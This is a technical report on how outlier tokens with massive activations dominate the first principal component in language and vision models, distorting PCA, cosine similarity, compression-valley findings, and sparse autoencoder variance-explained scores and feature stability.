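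### Why PCA has a breakdown point of zero

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the sample that must be replaced to move the estimate anywhere. It is one half for the median but zero for PCA, because for any fraction $p$, a large enough distance $M$ makes $pM^2$ exceed the variance of the largest ordinary component. A single token among $N$ has $p=1/N$, so in the example above it sets the direction of PC1 when its distance exceeds $\sqrt{0.04N}$.

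Real outlier tokens can be far enough out to determine PC1. Delisle and Tan estimate PC1 from 50,000 activations, and in a sample of that size one token can determine it if it lies about 45 times as far out as an ordinary token. GPT-2's outliers lie roughly 47 times as far out. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.88% of tokens exceed the norm cut-off and PC1 has 99.9% of the variance, which by the formula puts the outliers at about 220 times the ordinary distance. One such token could determine PC1 in a sample of a million. Robust forms of PCA tolerate a larger fraction of outliers than standard PCA does.

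### PC1 shares across models and layers

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share at the middle layer of ten language models. On held-out Wikipedia text they list these values for nine of them:

| Model | PC1 share |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% |
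| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% |

The tenth model is Llama-3.1-70B. Model size does not explain the ranking, since the larger Gemma model has the lowest share and Pythia-6.9B has a slightly lower share than Pythia-1.4B.

The share also depends on the layer. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan ran the same text through the trained model and through three copies with random weights (layers are numbered from 0):

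| Activations | PC1, trained | PC2, trained | PC1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

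The overall pattern matches the rise, plateau and fall that Sun and colleagues found in the largest activations of other models. The low share after the final normalisation is also expected, because outliers then have no more influence than other tokens.

The untrained copies show that a dominant direction does not arise from the architecture or the text without training, and it appears early in training. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, followed Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B through 143,000 training steps and found that the first token's extreme norm emerged around step 1,000.

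PC1 inflates the total variance in the middle layers, which makes the second component's share look negligible. At layer 3, the second component has 0.8% of the total variance but about 11% of the variance outside PC1. The ordinary tokens still have their own leading directions, though their small shares of the total make them look like noise.

### Which tokens are responsible

If a few tokens determine PC1, refitting PCA without them should change PC1 substantially. Delisle and Tan tried this by dropping the token at the first position of every text, where massive activations are most common.

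| Model and setting | All tokens | First position dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% |

The first position accounts for almost the whole effect in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, because those two models also have massive activations later in the text. About 2.9% of Pythia-1.4B's tokens exceed the norm cut-off, while only about 1.3% of tokens come first in a text.

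Removing only some of the outliers does little to reduce PC1's share of the variance when they are this extreme. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $pM^2$ is about 890. Removing 99 of every 100 outliers would lower it to about 9, and PC1 would still explain 90% of the variance.

By default, Llama's tokeniser puts a special start token before each text, and in the default run the massive activations that matter for PC1 sit on that token. In the second Llama run, Delisle and Tan switched this setting off, so each text began with its own first word. Dropping the first position now left PC1 with 91.3% of the variance, which means that tokens further along had become outliers too. Delimiters are the most likely candidates, given where other models form massive activations. A researcher who tests Llama-3.1-8B only with the start token might conclude that skipping the first position solves the problem, and then find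 that it fails on text without that token.

In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the PC1 share is only 8.8% without the start token, even with the first position included, so the outlier comes from the start token itself, and an ordinary word in first position doesn't replace it. Dropping the first position in the default run left the share at 66.7%, but dropping all special tokens as well lowered it to 14.9%, probably because padding had moved some start tokens out of the first position.

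A cut-off on the norm finds outliers wherever they occur. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the 0.8% of tokens above the cut-off lowered PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

PC1's share of the variance also depends on passage length. If each passage has a fixed number of outliers, making it four times as long divides $p$ by four. In Delisle and Tan's figures for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 had 87.6% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens. From that share, the formula gives 64% for 512 tokens and 31% for 2,049, close to the measured 67% and 33%. Two studies of the same layer can therefore report very different PC1 shares just because they used passages of different lengths.

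### What PC1 measures

When outliers determine PC1, a token's coordinate along it mostly indicates whether the token is an outlier. Delisle and Tan examined 65,535 activations from layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and found a correlation above 0.999 between this coordinate and the token's norm. The correlation was equally high among tokens at the first position and among tokens at all later positions. But they used Pearson's correlation, which is sensitive to outliers. A few tokens with a huge norm and a huge PC1 coordinate would push it close to 1 even if the two were unrelated among ordinary tokens, so the result doesn't show that PC1 tracks the norm for those tokens.

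PC1 also had a cosine of 0.949 with the mean activation, because the outliers shift the mean along the same direction $u$ in which they add variance.

To find out what else PC1 might encode, Delisle and Tan fitted linear regressions that predicted properties of each token, and tested them on separate articles. These are the fractions of variance that the regressions explained in Pythia-1.4B:

| Predicted quantity | From PC1 alone | From the activation without PC1 |
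|---|---|---|
| Token frequency (log) | 0.002 | 0.926 |
| Attention to the first token in the next layer | 0.011 | 0.850 |
| Position in the text (log) | 0.205 | 0.925 |
| Uncertainty of the next-token prediction | 0.048 | 0.736 |

PC1 does best on position, as expected of a direction that singles out first tokens. The better random directions did just as well on position, reaching 0.207, but the corresponding figure for random directions orthogonal to PC1 was only 0.050. A random direction always overlaps slightly with PC1, and because PC1 has about 96% of the variance, this overlap accounts for about 96% of the variance along a random direction on average. Outliers can therefore affect almost any projection of the raw activations, including projections unrelated to PCA.

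PC1 is somewhat more informative in a few other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 32% of the variance in how surprising the next token was, and in Gemma-2-9B, it explained 13% of the variance in attention to the first token.

### Cosine similarity and rogue dimensions

Researchers noticed this problem in cosine similarity before they noticed it in SAEs. In 2019 Ethayarajh reported that contextual word vectors are highly anisotropic, meaning that two randomly chosen words have a high cosine similarity. In GPT-2's final layer, the similarity between almost any two words was close to 1. One interpretation was that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which would make anisotropy a property of the whole space.

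Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high average cosine similarity between token vectors to a few dimensions, which they called rogue dimensions. The cosine of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is a sum with one term per dimension, $a_ib_i/(\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert)$, so the average similarity splits exactly into contributions from each dimension. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text. In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, one dimension contributed more than 99%.

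The term covers what this report calls constant offsets and massive activations, which affect cosine similarity differently. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. An offset like this raises the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens. Massive activations on 1% of tokens barely change the average, because only one pair in 10,000 consists of two outliers, but the two tokens in such a pair point in almost the same direction. In most layers of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between tokens in first position, against 0.623 between tokens elsewhere.

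Subtracting the mean removes an offset, but with massive activations it can create similarity that was not there before. In the example with $p=1\%$ and $M=50$, centring moves each ordinary token by 0.5 units in the direction opposite to $u$. If ordinary tokens initially have an average cosine of zero, centring raises it to about 0.2 and makes the average cosine between an ordinary token and an outlier about −0.45, regardless of the tokens' content.

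Rogue dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the recomputed cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. Yet setting the rogue dimensions to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's result, where deleting PC1 from GPT-2 caused a large loss, but Timkey and van Schijndel edited only the last four layers, after most of the attention heads that could use the extreme values had already run.

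The distortion had misled earlier studies of language models, which found that vectors from the final layers agreed poorly with human judgements of word similarity and took this as a sign that these layers lose general knowledge of meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel gave every dimension mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before comparing words, the final layers agreed with human judgements about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had a very high variance.

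### Dimension estimates, plots and compression valleys

A common way to estimate the effective dimension of a set of activations is to count the principal components needed to explain, say, 90% of the variance. If the ordinary tokens' variance is spread evenly over 25 directions, each accounts for 4% and the count is 23. Adding 1% of outliers at $M=50$ reduces the count to 1, although the ordinary tokens have not moved relative to one another.

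Outliers also compress plots of the first two components. In the same example, if a plot 1,000 pixels wide covers 50 units, nearly all the ordinary tokens fall within a strip about 16 pixels wide. Averaging each text's activations before plotting reduces the outliers' effect but doesn't remove it. An outlier at 50 units on the first token shifts the average of a 32-token text by about 1.6 units and that of a 64-token text by about 0.8, so PC1 may sort the texts by length.

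The best-documented case of a published finding that outliers produced is the compression valley. In 2025, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the activations of a text spread across directions, using an entropy computed from the singular values $\sigma_j$ of the matrix that has one row per token:

$$H=-\sum_j q_j\log q_j,\qquad q_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

The entropy is high when many directions have similar weight and close to zero when one direction has nearly all of it. Entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered near the final ones. Skean and colleagues attributed the drop to an information bottleneck, in which the model discards unnecessary detail.

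Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one massive activation is enough to cause the drop. Let $A$ be the squared norm of the first token, $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others, and $\alpha$ the average squared cosine between the others and the first token, weighted by their squared norms. The largest squared singular value is the most that the squared projections of all the tokens onto any one unit direction can add up to. Choosing the first token's own direction gives

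$$\sigma_1^2\ge A+\alpha R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_1\ge\frac{A+\alpha R}{A+R}.$$

In a text of 100 tokens whose first token has 50 times the norm of the others, $A=2{,}500$ and $R=99$. Even with $\alpha=0$, the top direction accounts for at least 96% of the total squared norm. The entropy is therefore at most 0.34, compared with 4.6 for 100 equally strong directions. Unlike PCA, this calculation does not subtract the mean, but with so few outliers that makes almost no difference.

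In the middle layers of Pythia-410M and Llama 3 8B, the bounds nearly matched the measured values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by deleting what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the start token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, whereas it fell to 0.02 bits in the unedited model. The drop depends on how large the first token's norm is relative to the others. In Gemma 7B, all tokens begin with large norms, and the entropy drops because the model shrinks every token except the first.

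Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still interpret the valley as compression that the model uses, and suggest that it helps explain why middle layers do best on tasks such as text classification. Their theorem doesn't support this interpretation. In the example with 100 tokens, the other 99 could all be orthogonal to one another and the entropy would still be close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 explains only 2.9% of the variance once the first position is removed, so the remaining tokens don't share a dominant direction. The middle layers may be better at classification, but a low entropy of the whole matrix isn't evidence that the model has compressed the text.

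Extreme tokens do not explain every report of low-dimensional activations. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, applied PCA to the activations of six models as they solved small word tasks, such as finding antonyms, from five examples. They first scaled every activation to length 1, so a few tokens with extreme norms cannot account for their result: thirty components explained 40% to 90% of the variance in spaces of about 5,000 dimensions. The prompts' shared template may be a simpler explanation, because all of them use the same separators, and repeated tokens also concentrate variance in a few directions.

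## What variance explained hides when some tokens are extreme

When PC1 has nearly all of the variance, a dictionary can explain nearly all of the variance by reconstructing that one direction. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a method that reproduced only each token's coordinate along PC1 would explain 99.89% of the variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on this layer explain 99.96%. Everything these SAEs learned about the text, apart from which tokens are outliers, accounts for the difference of 0.07 percentage points.

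### Splitting the score along PC1

Any reconstruction error is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same holds for the centred activation. Adding up over all tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU}=w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

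Each term on the right compares the error in one part of the space with the variance in that part, and $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance among the tokens being scored. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 is less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term almost vanishes. What remains is

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1},$$

which they call the dominance factor. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, and the factor is 1/0.00112, or roughly 890. The SAEs leave 0.037% of the total variance unexplained and 33% of the variance outside PC1.

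The table gives results for TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token, at a middle layer of each of nine models. The last column, the splice cost, is relevant later.

| Model | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 | 0.108 |
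| Pythia-160M | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.5 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22.2 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 0.080 |

The Qwen dictionary has the lowest total FVU of the nine and the Gemma-2-9B dictionary has the highest, 180 times as large, yet the Gemma dictionary is clearly better than the Qwen one on content FVU. The table lists the models from lowest total FVU to highest, which is also the order of their PC1 shares from highest to lowest, except that Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B swap places. Comparing total FVU across models therefore mostly compares how extreme their outliers are.

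Comparisons within a single layer are safer. If two dictionaries are scored on the same tokens and both reconstruct PC1 well, $w_1$ is the same for both, so the two scores rank them in the same order. But the differences in variance explained look tiny, since even halving the content error of the Qwen SAEs would raise it only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

### SAEs against PCA on the remaining variance

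With PC1 set aside, SAEs still do better than PCA. Delisle and Tan gave PCA 64 coefficients per token, all of them outside PC1, in two ways. Fixed PCA uses the 64 components that follow PC1 for every token. Adaptive PCA picks the 64 components with the largest coefficients on each token, so different tokens can use different ones. These are the content FVUs:

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
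|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% |

The SAEs outperformed adaptive PCA in all nine models, even though they had to reconstruct PC1 from the same 64 coefficients. But they could choose from four times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, while adaptive PCA can have at most as many directions as dimensions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of better directions from the benefit of having more of them.

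SAEs had their smallest advantage over adaptive PCA in Qwen-2.5-7B, where they left two thirds as much error, compared with 39% as much in GPT-2. Total FVU would have hidden the advantage in Qwen. If PCA were also given PC1, fixed PCA would explain about 99.93% of Qwen's total variance, adaptive PCA 99.95% and the SAE 99.96%.

### Pooled and per-token averages

The FVU defined so far is pooled. It divides the summed squared errors by the summed squared distances from the mean, so tokens far from the mean count for more. Alternatively, one can compute the ratio for each token and average the ratios, which gives every token the same weight.

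Suppose 1% of tokens lie 50 times as far from the mean as the rest. A dictionary reconstructs these outliers with a relative squared error of 0.01% and all other tokens with a relative squared error of 20%. The pooled fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.8%, while the per-token average is 19.8%. A paper could truthfully report either 99% or 80% of variance explained for this dictionary.

The per-token average isn't a fraction of the variance, and a token very close to the mean can dominate the average because its denominator is tiny. Averaging per token also doesn't fully remove the influence of the outliers, because they shift the mean. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they shift it so far that an ordinary token's squared distance from the mean is about 20 times the token's content part.

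Delisle and Tan's results confirm that when outlier tokens are excluded from an evaluation, the mean also has to be recomputed without them. When they scored the Qwen SAEs only on tokens below a norm cut-off but kept the original mean, total FVU was 1.4% and content FVU was 27.8%. The figures were 9.4% and 13.6% in GPT-2, where the outliers shift the mean much less.

Some papers do not subtract a mean. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides the squared error by the squared norm of the activation. Any part of the activation that is the same on every token then counts as explained variance. If the squared length of the mean equals the variance around it, a dictionary with an FVU of 40% scores 80% on this measure instead of 60%.

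### What released dictionaries leave unexplained

Most researchers use dictionaries that others have trained, so Delisle and Tan computed both scores on Wikipedia text for several public releases. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. It was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. The differences come from which tokens each release leaves out, how it scales the others, and the model itself.

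He et al. excluded the start-of-text and end-of-text tokens from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component accounts for only about 3% of the variance once the start token is removed, so the ratio must be close to 1. He et al. also rescaled the activations, but by a single factor for the whole data set, so any outlier stays just as far from the other tokens in relative terms.

Gao and colleagues kept the outliers in OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but they rescaled every activation to the same norm, which removes the outliers' extra weight in both training and the reported error. For one of their dictionaries, the content-to-total ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations. When Delisle and Tan scored the same dictionary in GPT-2's original units, the ratio was 10.9.

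For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) excluded start, end and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. Excluding them works well at most of the layers that Delisle and Tan checked, but less well in the middle of the network. The ratio is 1.25 at layer 12 of the 2B model and 1.56 at layer 21 of the 9B model, which implies that PC1 still accounts for about 20% and 36% of the variance, respectively. At the 9B layer, one dictionary with 16,000 features leaves 18% of the total variance and 28% of the content variance unexplained.

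Gemma Scope 2 uses almost the same procedure on the newer Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that they divided by one fixed number, masked special tokens when computing metrics, and otherwise largely kept the earlier training method. So the higher ratio probably reflects a difference between the models. In Gemma-3-1B, the only Gemma 3 model in the comparison, a ratio of 2.1 means that PC1 accounts for about half of the variance even without special tokens. Either massive activations on delimiters or a direction along which many ordinary tokens vary could produce this.

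Qwen Scope's figure has a different cause. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes removing activations with extremely large norms during training, but doesn't give the cut-off. The Qwen team found these outliers mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on first tokens. The SAEs therefore had little or no training on such tokens, and some reconstruct them very poorly. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, an SAE with 50 active features has a total FVU of 102% on unfiltered text, which is worse than always returning the mean. Its content FVU is about 17,800%.

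Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms lowers these figures to 24.0% and 24.7%. Nearly all of the error came from those tokens, and about half of it lay along PC1, so the dominance factor doesn't apply. Content FVU excludes one direction but still includes the outlier tokens, and a dictionary that reconstructs them badly can also have large errors in every other direction.

The total score can hide this failure. At layer 18, an SAE with 100 active features has a total FVU of 14.9% on all tokens and 27.7% on ordinary tokens, so it looks better when the evaluation includes the outliers, even though its content FVU on all tokens is 1,574%. At layer 30, the SAEs reconstruct the outliers well, and the ratio is about 4, as the dominance factor predicts. The outliers at that layer are less extreme, so they may have passed the Qwen team's filter.

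Passage length matters as well, because it changes the fraction of tokens that are outliers. Delisle and Tan scored a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on passages of three lengths:

| Tokens per passage | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

Variance explained falls from 97.6% to 88.1% as the passages get longer, even though the dictionary is the same and its content error decreases slightly.

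### Vision transformers with and without registers

The same gap appears in image models. Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs, with an average of 32 active features, on patch activations from layer 8 of DINOv2-base. The first principal component accounted for 96.2% of the variance. Total FVU was 0.013, but content FVU was 0.343, 26 times as high.

They then repeated the experiment on the version trained with registers, and on the original model after redirecting the output of 2 or 50 neurons to an added token.

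| DINOv2-base | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Registers raise total FVU to the level of content FVU, closing the gap between the two scores. Content FVU itself rises only from 0.34 to 0.44, while variance explained drops from 98.7% to 57%. Variance explained alone could therefore give the impression that registers make a model much harder to decompose. Part of the rise in content FVU may come from a change in what the score covers, since the outlier patches in the original model also contribute variance outside PC1. The experiment used only 512 training images from CIFAR-100, a collection of low-resolution photographs.

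Vision papers still use total variance explained as a main measure. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports a score of 0.9978 for an SAE trained on ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier. How good that score is depends on PC1's share of the variance. Assuming the SAE reconstructed PC1 perfectly, content FVU would be about 0.3% if PC1 had 20% of the variance and about 22% if it had 99%.

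### Does the variance outside PC1 matter to the model?

Content FVU weights every direction other than PC1 equally, but much of the variance in those directions may not affect the model's predictions. If so, a content error of 33% could be harmless. One way to check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the prediction loss rises.

Across the nine models in the first table, neither score predicts the splice cost. The rank correlation is about −0.1 for total FVU and 0.15 for content FVU. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU and the lowest splice cost, while Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU and the second-highest splice cost. Models differ in their sensitivity to errors, so a cross-model comparison is a hard test for any measure of reconstruction.

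Comparing dictionaries for the same layer is more informative. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on whitened activations, which are rescaled to make the variance more equal across directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening raised total FVU from 0.040% to 0.096% but lowered content FVU from 32% to 20%. The model's loss with the reconstruction spliced in fell from 2.505 to 2.465, so the model did better with the dictionary that had the higher total FVU. In GPT-2, whitening lowered content FVU only slightly, from 13.7% to 13.4%, and the loss rose from 4.114 to 4.136. A large improvement in content FVU seems to help the model, but other changes can outweigh a small one.

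Content FVU also doesn't penalize a dictionary for losing PC1. A dictionary that set PC1 to its mean and made no other error could have a content FVU of zero, even though this change badly damages Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions. Reports of content FVU should therefore include the error along PC1 or the splice cost.

Researchers knew before the work on PC1 that the size of an error is a poor predictor of its effect. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compared an SAE's reconstruction with random points at the same distance from the original activation. At every layer of the tested model, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The effect of an error therefore also depends on its direction, which no version of FVU takes into account beyond separating PC1 from the rest.

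The classification tasks described earlier also test whether the features contain usable information about the text. Removing PC1 from the full activations changed average accuracy on these tasks by less than 0.2 percentage points in each of eight models, so nearly all the useful information lies in the part that has little weight in total FVU.

Delisle and Tan also ran sparse probes on these tasks, which are classifiers that may use only a few features. For each task they chose the 20 features most informative about the label, averaged them over up to 64 tokens, and fitted a logistic regression. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on activations without PC1:

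| Model | Ordinary SAE | SAE without PC1 | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.9% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.8% | 80.1% | 86.4% |

The two kinds of SAE differed in accuracy by less than one point in all eight models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing PC1 before training cut content FVU by a third, but average accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, within the margin of error. The ordinary SAE had evidently already captured most of what 20 features can contribute to these broad categories. Tasks that depend on finer detail might be more affected by the content it missed.

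Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a larger comparison of seven kinds of SAE trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, also found that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more useful features. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of their dictionary, scored slightly worse on reconstruction than the best alternatives. But at typical sparsity levels, they did best on several tests of whether features separate concepts cleanly and came close to the best on sparse probing.

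## Why a dominant direction makes dictionary features unstable

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds can reconstruct it equally well and still contain different features. Some of this disagreement is unrelated to outliers, but massive activations add to it, and the added disagreement affects the features that appear to matter most in the model.

### How much two runs share

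Extra training runs reduce the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. Two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. When they trained nine on that layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. The proportion of shared features fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful.

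Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k=64$. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the dictionaries, but few features were near that average. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training, up to 10 billion tokens, reduced this unstable group only to about 8%.

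Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features fits other runs' unstable features almost as well as it fits that run's own. They suggest that different runs find the same region of activation space but end up with different axes within it. To see whether this could happen, they built synthetic data from 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while features for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

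More training data reduces some of this instability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million.

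Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of two such runs converge if the runs have the same objective, enough data and successful optimisation, and the features are identifiable. Features are identifiable when every best solution contains the same ones. A dominant PC1 gives the TopK objective several equally good solutions with different features, and no amount of data fixes this.

### The most important features recur least

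The features that matter most to the model seem to be the easiest to find again. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a random set of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Delisle and Tan ranked features by zero-ablation importance in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, and found that the most important features were much less likely than the rest to have a match in another run. Depending on the model, 5% to 11% of the top 50 features had a match, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features picked at random.

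The inversion affects only the first hundred or so features, as these sharing rates show:

| Model | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10% | 5.5% | 46% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 6% | 39% | 62% | 48% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20% | 6% | 53% | 69% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 40% | 63% | 73% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 92% | 90% | 84% | 58% |

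The expected pattern returns in every model by the top 300 features. Over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive rank correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19.

The two Gemma models, which have the lowest PC1 shares, show no inversion. The correlation between PC1 share and top-50 sharing is −0.93 across ten models, but these come from only five families and are a small sample. A comparison within Pythia-1.4B is more convincing. PC1 accounts for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, where top-50 sharing is 14% and 8%, but only 11% at the last layer, where top-50 sharing is 96%.

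This also suggests why Gerasimov and colleagues saw no inversion in GPT-2. Their TopK SAEs explained 89% of the variance. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance, as in Delisle and Tan's data, any SAE that reconstructed PC1 well would have explained at least 97%. The outliers therefore probably had little weight in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. They also removed random samples of unstable features, which would have diluted the effect of a few dozen very damaging ones.

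### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose an activation lies entirely along PC1, so it equals $av$, where $v$ is a unit vector along PC1 and $a > 0$. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly using a single feature with direction $v$ and coefficient $a$.

Now choose any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and define two unit directions on either side of PC1:

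$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u .$$

When we add them, the parts along $u$ cancel and leave $2\cos\theta\,v$. Therefore

$$av=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_++d_-).$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\theta$ and every $u$, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. The encoder can compute the coefficients because each is the PC1 coordinate divided by $2\cos\theta$. If $a$ is negative for some tokens, two more features pointing the opposite way reconstruct them.

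Two runs can therefore both reconstruct the activations perfectly without having any matching features. If they use the same angle $\theta$ but the second run's $u$ is perpendicular to the first run's, each direction in one pair has a cosine of $\cos^2\theta$ with each direction in the other. When $\theta$ exceeds about 33 degrees, this cosine falls below the matching threshold of 0.7, so none of the features match.

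With $\theta=60°$ and $a=100$, each coefficient is $100/(2\times 0.5)=100$. The two add up to 200, while the aligned feature needs only 100. Delisle and Tan prove that the aligned solution always has the smallest sum. Suppose some features with unit directions $d_j$ and nonnegative coefficients $z_j$ reconstruct $x$ exactly, and let $e$ be the unit vector along $x$. Taking the dot product of both sides with $e$ gives

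$$\lVert x\rVert=\sum_j z_j\,(e^\top d_j)\le\sum_j z_j ,$$

because the dot product of two unit vectors is at most 1. The two sides are equal only if every active feature points exactly along $x$. An $\ell_1$ penalty adds up the coefficients, so at equal reconstruction error it favours the aligned feature over every alternative. TopK limits the number of coefficients and puts no price on their size. With $k=64$, one aligned feature and a pair at 60 degrees both have a loss of zero.

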